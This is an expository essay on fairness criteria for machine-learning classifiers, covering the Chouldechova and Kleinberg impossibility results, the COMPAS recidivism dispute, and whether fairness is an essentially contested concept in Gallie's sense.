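# Is fairness in machine learning an essentially contested concept? Calibration, equalised odds, demographic parity and Gallie's routes to resolution

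## Three criteria for a fair classifier and why they conflict

Fairness in machine learning, or algorithmic fairness, is the study of when a system that learns from data is fair to the people it sorts. It draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Lenders use such systems to predict who will repay, employers to predict who will do well in a job, and courts to predict which defendants will be arrested again if released. The field has a great many formal criteria for fairness, most of which compare how a system performs for different groups of people. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point to a 2018 survey that lists 20 criteria for yes-or-no classification alone.

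Much of the debate concerns three criteria: calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity. Roughly, calibration requires a given risk score to correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group, equalised odds requires the classifier to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group, and demographic parity requires it to select the same share of every group. Each has had supporters who treat it as the definition of a fair classifier. In 2016 and 2017 researchers proved that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, a classifier whose predictions are informative but imperfect cannot meet all three.

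### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule that uses known facts about a person to predict one that is still unknown, the outcome. In the simplest case the outcome either occurs or does not, such as whether police rearrest a released defendant within two years. The prediction is then either a yes, also called a flag, or a no. Statisticians call a yes a "positive" prediction even when it is bad news for the person. A positive prediction is unwelcome in criminal justice but usually welcome in hiring. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this difference as a frequent source of confusion.

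Many classifiers start from a risk score, a number that expresses how likely the outcome is for people with certain features. They then flag everyone who scores above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, flagging everyone whose probability of the outcome exceeds one half minimises the total harm from errors. If wrong flags are worse, the threshold should be higher.

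The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome actually occurs. It depends on the group and on how the outcome is measured, and the classifier's designer cannot control it.

After the outcomes have come in, each person belongs in one of four cells. Together the cells make up the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | True positive | False negative |
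| Outcome does not occur | False positive | True negative |

Nearly everything that follows depends on which denominator is used to turn these counts into percentages. Dividing by a row total gives rates among people with the same outcome. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome does not occur. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among people for whom it does, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of that same group not flagged, or 1 − TPR. Dividing by a column total instead gives rates among people who received the same prediction, such as the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs.

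Rates calculated from the rows of a confusion matrix are easy to confuse with rates calculated from its columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is actually 1 − PPV. This definition hides the central conflict because it makes equal false positive rates and equal predictive values the same requirement.

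### The criteria as formulas

Y = 1 means the outcome occurs, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags the person, S is the person's score and G is their group. The expression P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) is the probability of the outcome among members of group A with score s.

**Calibration.** A given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes this condition, for every score s, as

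P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

A stricter form also requires both sides to equal s, so that in each group about 15% of the people with a score of 15% turn out to have the outcome. Barocas and colleagues call the weaker form sufficiency, and they prove that scores that satisfy it can be made to satisfy the stricter form just by relabelling each score with the actual frequency of the outcome at that score.

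**Predictive parity.** Among people flagged by a yes-or-no classifier, the same share in each group turn out to have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in both groups. It resembles calibration with fewer score values, but a calibrated score can fail it once somebody applies a threshold. Suppose the only scores above the threshold are 60% and 90%, and both are accurate in both groups. If 40 of the 50 flagged people in group A have the 90% score, 42 of the 50 flags are correct, or 84%. If only 10 of the 50 flagged people in group B have it, 33 are correct, or 66%. Flags are correct less often in group B, even though each score is equally accurate in both groups, because a larger share of group B's flagged people have the 60% score.

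**Equalised odds.** False positive rates and false negative rates are each the same across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as independence between the prediction and the group, conditional on the outcome. For a yes-or-no classifier that comes to

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

For y = 0, the formula requires equal false positive rates across groups, and for y = 1 it requires equal true positive rates and therefore equal false negative rates. Chouldechova calls this condition error rate balance.

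**Demographic parity.** The same share of each group receives the positive classification:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, is the only one of the three criteria that does not involve the outcome Y, so one can check it without knowing how anyone's case turned out.

### Two groups of a hundred people

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. The outcome will occur for 50 people in group A and 35 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 35%. A tool scores everyone at either 80% or 20% and flags those who score 80%. In group A it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In group B it flags 25 people, 20 of them correctly. A flagged person therefore has an 80% chance of the outcome in either group. Among people who aren't flagged, the outcome occurs for 10 of 50 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B, or 20% in each group. The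 tool is calibrated and also satisfies predictive parity.

The tool's error rates still differ between the groups. Of the 50 people in group A for whom the outcome will not occur, the tool flags 10, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B it flags 5 of 65, or 7.7%. The true positive rates are 80% in group A and 57% in group B.

A different tool might satisfy equalised odds by having a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It would flag 50 people in group A, as before. In group B it would flag 28 of the 35 people for whom the outcome occurs and 13 of the other 65, a total of 41. But the outcome would occur for 80% of the people flagged in group A and only 68% of those flagged in group B.

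Neither tool flags equal numbers of people in the two groups. For the calibrated tool to reach demographic parity with group A's flags unchanged, it would have to flag 25 more people in group B. If the 75 low-scoring members of group B all have the same score, those 25 must be picked at random from people with a 20% chance of the outcome. On average, that adds 5 correct flags and 20 wrong ones.

| | Flags | Correct | Wrong | PPV | FPR | TPR |
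|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, under every tool | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, calibrated tool | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 7.7% | 57% |
| Group B, equalised odds | 41 | 28 | 13 | 68% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, demographic parity | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 38% | 71% |

Group B's false positive rate was well under half of group A's under the calibrated tool, but it is nearly twice group A's under demographic parity.

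### Chouldechova's identity

A short equation in Chouldechova's paper shows that the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds is not the result of contrived numbers, and that a better tool would not avoid it.

Take any group of N people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for Np of them, so the number of correct flags is Np × TPR. It does not occur for N(1 − p), so the number of wrong flags is N(1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is therefore [(1 − p)/p] × [FPR/TPR]. But the predictive value fixes the same ratio: if a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

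FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Under the calibrated tool, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.538 × 0.25 × 0.571 = 0.077 for group B, as counted above.

If the two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are equal across groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. A designer can equalise any two of PPV, FPR and TPR across groups with different base rates, but the third will differ.

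Chouldechova's statement of the result omits two exceptions. In the first, the tool flags nobody wrongly, so PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates. For example, a tool that flags only 20 people in group A and 14 in group B, all correctly, has a PPV of 100%, an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 40% in both groups. Its predictions are not perfect, because it misses most of the cases. The second exception is a useless tool that never flags anyone correctly.

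### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a companion result about the scores themselves, and there the loopholes close further. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict form where the score equals the actual frequency.
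- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome does not occur have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome does occur have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible, meaning that every person's outcome can be known with certainty from the available facts.

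The proof takes a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it for whom the outcome occurs, so the average score is the base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people for whom the outcome does not occur and y the average score of those for whom it does. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who will have the outcome then scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, which is perfect prediction. In the example, the calibrated tool gives people who will have the outcome an average score of 68% in group A and 54% in group B. For people who will not, the averages are 32% and 25%.

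When the base rates are equal, some scores satisfy all three conditions, such as giving everyone the base rate as their score, but a carelessly designed tool can still violate any of them.

Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not remove the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which the smaller the departures from the conditions, the closer the case must be to perfect prediction or equal base rates. Benger and Ligett have since studied relaxed forms of calibration and equalised odds in more detail in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by tools that use group membership, tools without access to it, or a judge who estimates risks from experience.

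### Where demographic parity comes in

Demographic parity also conflicts with each of the other two criteria, but the exceptions differ. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as requiring equal average scores across groups. The average of a calibrated score is the base rate, so the averages can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates. Even perfect prediction does not remove the conflict, since a flawless classifier in the example flags 50 people in group A and 35 in group B.

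That result holds when both criteria apply to the same output, but it can be avoided by applying calibration to the score and demographic parity to the decision. For example, a tool might give 25 people in each group a score of 80%, and the other 75 a score of 40% in group A and 20% in group B. These scores can be perfectly calibrated, since they add up to the right totals of 50 and 35. A threshold of 50% then flags 25 people in each group, 20 of them correctly. The decision therefore satisfies both predictive parity and demographic parity, but it fails equalised odds because the true positive rate is 40% in group A and 57% in group B.

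Equalised odds can replace demographic parity in this arrangement. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which an algorithm supplies calibrated scores, a human decision-maker applies a threshold to them, and the final decisions have equal error rates. He adds that this requires the human to do nothing more than apply the threshold, which may not be acceptable in practice.

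When base rates differ between groups, no useful classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity, even if it makes no errors. The share of a group that a classifier flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, or FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so if their base rates differ, these shares are equal only when TPR = FPR. The classifier then flags people who will have the outcome at the same rate as people who will not, as a coin toss would. Kleinberg and colleagues do not mention this exception when they describe the conflict, while Buyl and De Bie allow for it by saying that the two criteria can hold together only in trivial cases.

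### The COMPAS dispute

The proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, sold to American courts and probation services. The tool turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism. It does not use race as an input. In May 2016 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

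ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, which the journalists obtained through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county mainly used the scores to decide on pretrial release, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To compare errors, they used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within those two years as recidivism, and a score of 5 or more (above "low") as a flag.

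The published counts for Black and white defendants give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Unflagged people with a new arrest | 35% | 29% |

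ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among defendants who were arrested again, it rated white people low-risk far more often than Black people.

Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied that error rates were the wrong measure. They set out to show predictive parity and "accuracy equity", meaning that the scale separates recidivists from others about equally well in both groups. They reported an AUC of roughly 0.7, which is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist. ProPublica's own measure of the same kind was lower but almost identical by race, at 62.3% for Black and 62.5% for white defendants. On predictive parity, 63% of flagged Black defendants and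 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again, a small difference that runs counter to the charge of bias against Black defendants. A separate group, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, tested the scores and found them calibrated.

Both sets of figures were right. They come from the same four counts for each group, which ProPublica divided by the row totals and Northpointe by the column totals. ProPublica had itself published the predictive values. Looking back, Raghavan writes that the two sides disagreed about the right way to measure racial bias, not about the data.

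The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times that for white defendants. Under the identity, this ratio is the product of three others: 1.6 for the difference in base rates, 0.85 for the slightly higher predictive value among Black defendants, and 1.4 for their higher true positive rate. Because the base rates differed and the predictive values were nearly equal, some gap in error rates was unavoidable. The size of the gap and its split between false positives and false negatives also depended on the scores and the threshold.

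Critics of ProPublica argued that its threshold was too low. Chouldechova tried a range of thresholds on the same data and also found large gaps in error rates at the higher threshold the critics preferred. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores (8 and over) as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Differences in criminal history account for part of the gap at the original threshold. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

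The effect of closing the gap in false positive rates depends on how strictly a designer enforces predictive parity. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the predictive values exactly equal, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. If the predictive values may differ by even a few percentage points, the range of possible error rates becomes quite wide. The theorems therefore rule out exact equality on all measures at once, but leave a designer considerable choice about how large each inequality will be.

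*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica cut off its sample by screening date, which left too many recidivists in the two-year file. The mistake raised the file's overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it undermines the exact figures of 63% and 59% more than it undermines ProPublica's main finding.

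The other problem, which is harder to correct, is that everyone in the dispute was counting arrests, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest did reoffend. Buyl and De Bie point out that if police watch one group more closely, arrest rates are no longer comparable between groups. Base rates, error rates and predictive values would then all be wrong, and nobody could tell by how much from these records alone.

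None of this determines which criterion a court should adopt. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if its proper use involves endless but reasonable dispute about what that proper use is. Is fairness in classification such a concept? Can people end the dispute by discovering a shared meaning, generally conforming to one meaning or splitting the word into several concepts, or can they only explain why it must continue?

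## What Gallie meant by an essentially contested concept

People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera normally agree on what those words mean, so an expert can settle the question by examining the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, examining it won't help unless they agree on what counts as one. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, starts from this contrast and describes a group of concepts whose users never reach that kind of agreement. His main examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

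Each of these concepts has different uses, which serve different purposes for different artistic schools, political parties or churches. The disputes continue even after somebody points this out. Each side still insists that its own use is the correct one, or the only important one, and offers arguments and evidence for it. In practical life, people usually attribute such a dispute to a clash of interests or tastes that the arguments merely conceal. In philosophy, they attribute it to a deep-seated intellectual compulsion. Gallie accepts that some endless disputes are like that, but he argues that others are genuine disputes, which respectable arguments and evidence sustain even though no argument of any kind can resolve them. Essentially contested concepts are those that inevitably give rise to genuine disputes of this kind.

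### The invented championship

Gallie invents a sports championship to show how a concept could work like this. It has no points system, official judges or fixed season. The game resembles skittles, in that players only bowl at objects, and the title belongs to the team that plays it best. Each team's style relies mainly on one quality, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. But every team needs at least a little of each, because nobody can bowl with speed alone.

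Every team has a core of loyal supporters and tries to win over floating ones, partly through its play and partly through the noise and persuasiveness of its fans. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the effective champion. The other supporters still call their own team "the true champions" or "morally the champions". They keep trying to convert people because they believe their team plays best, not just because they want to be in the majority. The teams are therefore competing both for the title and over the criteria for awarding it.

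### The seven conditions

Gallie sets out seven conditions, which the championship illustrates:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement. To call a team "the champions" is to praise it.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole. Good bowling combines speed, direction, height, swerve and spin.
3. The achievement is variously describable. People can rank its parts in different orders of importance, and at the outset none of these rankings is absurd or contradictory.
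4. The achievement is open. Changing circumstances may alter what it involves, in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe. On an alley that doesn't suit fast bowling, the speed team may earn its praise by showing what speed can do when everything is against it.
5. People use the concept aggressively and defensively. Each party knows that others dispute its use, has some appreciation of their criteria, and maintains its own use against theirs.
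6. The concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority all its users acknowledge. In the championship this is an earlier team, or a succession of teams, whose play everyone accepts as the way to play the game.
7. It is probable, or at least plausible, that the continuous competition among users sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

In a footnote, Gallie explains why he thinks the first four conditions are all necessary. Anything with several dimensions can be classified in several ways. Insisting on one classification would be absurd for a purely factual matter, unless there were some special reason for it, but it makes sense for an achievement, because one description may be better for moral or aesthetic persuasion than another that is logically its equal. Experience might still lead everyone to prefer the same ranking, but the openness of the achievement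 makes this unlikely, since future conditions may bring out unnoticed merits in another team's play. He also suspects that no purely factual concept meets the second, third and fourth conditions.

### Contested or merely confused

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept, but Gallie sees that they leave an objection unanswered. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so that "the champions" means the best fast bowlers to one group of fans and the best straight bowlers to the other. Both groups could then be right, and two separate titles would end the quarrel. "The champions" would be a radically confused concept, a single term for two or more concepts that people only need to tell apart. The fans would still be praising something complex and open, and arguing about it with some understanding of each other's criteria, but they would be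 wrong to think that all the teams were playing the same game.

He adds the exemplar to rule this out. Suppose every team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of the same original side. The teams are then all trying to carry on that side's play, and they weight its features differently because it had many. No general principle can determine which team has carried it on best, since each has faced different difficulties and exploited different advantages.

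A common exemplar gives the teams something to compete over, and the seventh condition concerns whether that competition is worth continuing. The speed team might never have become so good without trying to win supporters from the team that specialises in direction, and vice versa. This gives all the teams a reason to keep using the concept, though it does not show that any one of them is right. Gallie qualifies this defence heavily. The rivalry might wreck the activity it is supposed to improve. Even if the play improves, the harm may outweigh the benefit, for instance if players and fans ruin themselves by neglecting their work or split into savage political factions.

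Both of the added conditions have critics. The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that how a concept works now is logically independent of its history, so an original exemplar can't determine whether the concept is essentially contested. He asked whether relations between the Christian churches would be any different if historians disproved the existence of Christ. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, replies that the exemplar of Christianity is an early stage of a tradition, with its texts, institutions and practices, rather than one man. Stories about Jesus could play the same part in that tradition as a real person. Evnine accepts that a concept's status then depends on the past, but doesn't find this strange. On a well-known theory, what the word "water" refers to depends on the nature of the samples to which people first applied it, whatever later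 speakers know about chemistry.

Evnine argues that the parties to an essentially contested concept are disputing an inheritance. He compares them to two children who both claim their parents' cow. The younger says that the parent loved her best, and the elder points to the neighbours' custom of leaving everything to the firstborn. A court could decide between the children, but no court has the authority to decide who the true heirs of a religious or artistic tradition are. This explains how a dispute can be reasoned and still have no end. Evidence that the founders cared little about some feature would weaken a claim that rests on it, but would not prove that anyone is the heir. Evnine's reading fits Christianity and art well, but he accepts that it makes writers who apply the label to freedom, power or social justice mostly mistaken.

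Evnine is less willing to defend the seventh condition. People who believed that their quarrel was good for the tradition would have to be partly pretending when they fought over it, but rival claimants to Christianity have burnt and tortured one another in earnest. The condition may suit sport and art, which have a playful side, but Evnine thinks it holds only in very exceptional circumstances.

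### Art, democracy and social justice

Gallie asks only whether his real examples meet the conditions closely enough to explain how people argue about them. He thinks the idea of a Christian life comes closest. Art critics have at various times stressed the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition in which the artist works, and communication between artist and audience. But Gallie admits that art has had many independent traditions, so the requirement of a single exemplar does not apply in any simple way.

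Democracy can be described in at least three ways. It may mean primarily that a majority of citizens can choose and remove governments, that all citizens can attain political office regardless of race, creed or sex, or that citizens take an active part in political life at every level. Its exemplar is a long and rather vague tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality, and Gallie points to the many movements that claim inspiration from the French Revolution. He is much less sure that competition between rival uses of "democracy" is beneficial. He asks whether it is more likely to inflame conflicts between nations than to improve anyone's democracy, and leaves the question open.

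Gallie gives about a page to social justice, the example closest to fairness. He finds only two descriptions of it, whereas his other concepts seem to allow an indefinite number. The first is based on merit and defines a just society as one whose arrangements give deserving individuals their due return. The second is based on cooperation, in which people work together to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share the products so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. He labels the two liberal and socialist, but thinks both appear in any morality worthy of the name. In the Gospel parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who made the most of his money, while in the parable of the vineyard, the owner pays the same wage to those who worked all day and those who came at the end. Parents, too, sometimes encourage a child to show what he or she can do and sometimes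 to help the family.

Gallie does not test social justice against the seven conditions, and he names no exemplar for it. It interests him because a concept with exactly two descriptions might bridge the essentially contested concepts and the central concepts of ethics, which seem to have only one. Evnine, who works from a 1964 reprint, reads him as arguing that social justice is not a good example. The 1956 text does not go that far. It lists social justice among the live examples and later, in a passage about duty, cites it as an essentially contested concept.

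### The three routes in Gallie's text

On the first page of the paper, before any of this, Gallie asks how a philosopher could clarify a concept whose proper use people dispute. He says the history of philosophy suggests three ways. Popular summaries of the paper present them as three ways to resolve the dispute, and get one of them wrong:

| | In a common summary | In Gallie's paper |
|---|---|---|
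| First | Discover a new meaning on which all disputants can agree | Discover a meaning on which all can agree, and persuade others of the discovery |
| Second | Convince all disputants to conform to one meaning | Propose a meaning to which the disputants might decide to conform |
| Third | Declare that the word names several different concepts | "Prove or explain the necessity" of the contest |

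The first route, shared meaning, is much the same in both versions. In the second route, conformity, Gallie leaves the decision to the disputants, who adopt the proposal because they would rather do so than go on disagreeing. Nobody forces it on them, and they need not believe it is the true meaning.

The third entries have almost nothing in common. Splitting a word into several concepts removes the contest by showing that the parties were never disagreeing. The explanatory route in Gallie's paper leaves the contest in place and shows why, given certain conditions, it had to arise. Gallie thought that understanding this could improve the arguments. His model is Immanuel Kant's treatment of the antinomies, which are pairs of opposed claims, each with an apparently sound proof, such as that the world had a beginning in time and that it had none. Kant argued that people inevitably run into such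 conflicts when they reason about the world as a whole, which lies beyond any possible experience. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation of more than 500 pages on Gallie's thesis and its critics, gives the same three routes as Gallie's paper, and splitting is not among them.

The paper presents splitting as the right treatment for a radically confused concept. If splitting ended a dispute by showing that the parties had been talking past each other, the concept was not essentially contested to begin with. Splitting can still end a dispute, though, so it should be considered as a fourth route alongside the three that Gallie lists.

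Gallie presents his three routes as forms that clarification has taken in the past, not as remedies for essentially contested concepts. He notes that philosophers of his day had come to expect something more complicated and elusive. His own paper is closest to the third route, since it offers a single hypothesis to explain why certain disputes go on. The first route cannot work for any concept that fits his definition, because no argument can resolve a dispute over such a concept. Gallie contrasts these concepts with scientific theories, most of which are eventually decisively defeated.

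If argument brought lasting agreement on what makes a classifier fair, that would count against the claim that fairness in classification is essentially contested in Gallie's sense. Agreement reached in other ways would not, because people might conform to one criterion for convenience, or because a law required it, and still believe that another was right. Pennanen points out in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* that Gallie did not rule out temporary agreement for practical reasons. Lasting agreement through argument could refute the claim, but even many years of disagreement could not prove that the dispute will never end.

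### Contested, contestable or just heated

In 1979 the political theorist Barry Clarke distinguished two claims that the phrase "essentially contested" tends to conflate. A concept is contested if people are disputing it, or will at some definite time. It is contestable if a conflict of ideas within it can produce disputes, whether or not anyone is having one. A concept might therefore be contested for accidental reasons, or contestable but undisputed for decades. The public dispute over COMPAS, for example, shows that people contest fairness in classification, but not that the concept itself causes the dispute.

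Many later writers prefer the term "contestable" to "contested". Pennanen suggests that Gallie may have chosen "contested" deliberately, because he seems to have thought that concepts acquire this character through a history of argument. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron included history in his 1994 definition of contestability. He calls a predicate contestable if people can plausibly explain its meaning in rival ways, if it carries evaluative force, and if as a result there is a history of using it to express rival standards. On this definition, a new dispute over a word is not enough to make it contestable, however reasonable both sides may be.

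Waldron also complained that in law reviews the phrase had come to mean something like "very hotly contested, with no resolution in sight", as Väyrynen reports in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*. Waldron listed over 40 concepts that writers in one legal database had described as essentially contested. In such uses "essentially" means little more than "very", whereas Waldron took it to mean that the disagreement is at the core of the concept and not only at its borders. People who argue over whether a skateboard is a vehicle agree about cars and lorries, but those who argue over whether democracy is mainly about elections or participation may disagree about the central cases.

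The complaint is about careless users, so it does not count against the thesis. But it does mean that calling a new concept essentially contested is no evidence that it meets the seven conditions. The phrase is now very common. Pennanen searched for it on Google Scholar in September 2020 and got 10,800 results, 7,450 of them from 2010 or later.

### A contest nobody can win

The philosopher John Gray raised a more basic objection in 1983. If a dispute by its nature cannot be won or lost, people who accept this would seem to have no reason to go on arguing.

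Pennanen collects several replies. Christine Swanton argues that a contest can have a point even if nobody can identify the best account of a concept, because the contest can still weed out bad ones. Michael Stokes adds that one account can be better than another without any measure of what is best, for instance if it advances all the same values more fully. Waldron mentions the more modest hopes of getting others to take certain considerations more seriously, or showing that rival views are less persuasive than people think. Andrew Mason points out that a judgement can be reasonable and still mistaken, so someone can hold that a concept is essentially contested and that their opponents are reasonable but wrong.

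Gallie's original paper also answers the charge that such arguing is irrational. He imagines a wavering supporter of one team who sees a rival team play outstandingly. This makes him understand more fully what he had always admired in his own team's play, and he changes his allegiance. His former companions stay loyal but are slightly shaken, and supporters of more distant teams at least take notice. All of them recognise that the performance has some force as evidence, although it is decisive only for him. Given what he knew before and his reasons for supporting his old team, his conversion is justified, and not just psychologically predictable. An argument can therefore be good without being able to convince everyone, but this gives no reason to expect the contest to end.

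Gray's criticism is more damaging to a stronger version of the thesis than to Gallie's own. The political theorist Steven Lukes held that the concept of power is essentially contested because standards of moral justification are relative to conflicting moral perspectives. Yet he also argued that his own account of power was superior, and Gray replied that his case for it rested on features of social reality that the rival accounts left out. If that case succeeds, people can choose between the accounts by reason. As Pennanen explains, Gallie's claim is weaker. There may be a best use of the concept, but no general principle lets anyone establish which it is. Calling a concept essentially contested in this sense does not imply that all accounts of it are equally good.

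### Contestable concepts that are not evaluative

Väyrynen argues that a concept is often contestable because it has several dimensions, which people can weight differently. Many philosophers have instead taken contestability to be a special feature of evaluative concepts. Väyrynen's main example is "painful". How painful something is depends at least on the pain's intensity and duration. Suppose someone has mild pain for most of one day and short bursts of severe pain on the next. Which day was more painful depends on how much weight one gives to each dimension. People can coherently disagree about those weights, and new circumstances may change them in ways that nobody could have prescribed.

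"Painful" therefore meets the second, third and fourth conditions. But Väyrynen denies that it is evaluative in meaning, since a person who thought that pain was not bad might be mistaken without misunderstanding the word. For readers who doubt this, he also gives the examples of species and money. Biologists weigh several criteria to decide whether two populations belong to the same species. Economists define money as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something may serve well as one of these and badly as another.

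These examples count strongly against Gallie's suspicion that no factual concept meets the three conditions. They count less against his definition, which lists being appraisive as a separate requirement. Väyrynen mainly criticises how later philosophers used the 1956 paper rather than trying to refute all of it, and he gives the last three conditions little or no role.

Väyrynen also observes that people sometimes settle such disputes by negotiation. Staff at a hospital that is short of pain relief have to decide whose condition counts as more painful, and they might agree to put intensity first. Policymakers might agree that, for the purpose at hand, distributive justice requires equality of opportunity before equality of income. These settlements look like small cases of the conformity route, so Gallie could accept them. They can also break down, because outsiders may object to the terms.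 In Väyrynen's view, a concept does not become less contestable merely because it has a stable interpretation that nobody currently disputes.

### Concept and conception

It remains unclear how people can share a concept while disagreeing about what it is, which Pennanen calls the unity problem. If they agree on its content, their dispute seems to concern something less than the concept itself. If they don't, they seem to be using different concepts, which leaves them nothing to dispute.

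The best-known answer distinguishes a concept, which is a shared abstract idea, from a conception, which is one party's account of what the idea requires. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the difference in 1972 by imagining that he tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has certain examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought about. He is also ready to admit that something he considered fair was unfair, if one of them convinces him. Admitting this would not change the instruction, because he meant the family to follow the concept of fairness and not his own conception of it at the time.

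According to Dworkin, a group shares the concept of unfairness if its members agree on many standard cases and test harder cases against them. They have different conceptions of unfairness if they disagree about why the standard cases are unfair, and so about which principles are more fundamental. Someone giving instructions can therefore tell people to act fairly and leave them to develop their own conception, or can lay down a conception, for instance by telling them to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A law that required lenders to use "fair" classifiers would leave them to develop a conception, while a law that required equal error rates would lay one down.

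The distinction between concept and conception is useful, but it doesn't fully solve the unity problem. Väyrynen points out that "conception" can mean a theory of what fairness is or a theory of which features make things fair. To use either, one must first determine how much belongs to the shared concept and how much to the conceptions, which is itself disputed. Pennanen adds that if everyone agrees on a core, the core is not what they contest. Evnine drops the idea of shared content, since on his reading a common inheritance is enough to make the dispute real. Dworkin's standard cases also give the parties something in common to argue from, although it is a set of judgements and not a tradition.

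After examining several proposals, Pennanen concludes that no special structure inside a concept can guarantee that people will contest it endlessly. He separates Gallie's conditions about what a concept means, roughly the first four, from those about how people use it, and explains the contest by use. In his reconstruction, a concept becomes essentially contested when people use it to find the best solution to an important human problem, try to persuade others to accept their solution, and treat some rival views as reasonable enough to argue with. "Sustainable development" can qualify, although the problem it addresses is fairly new.

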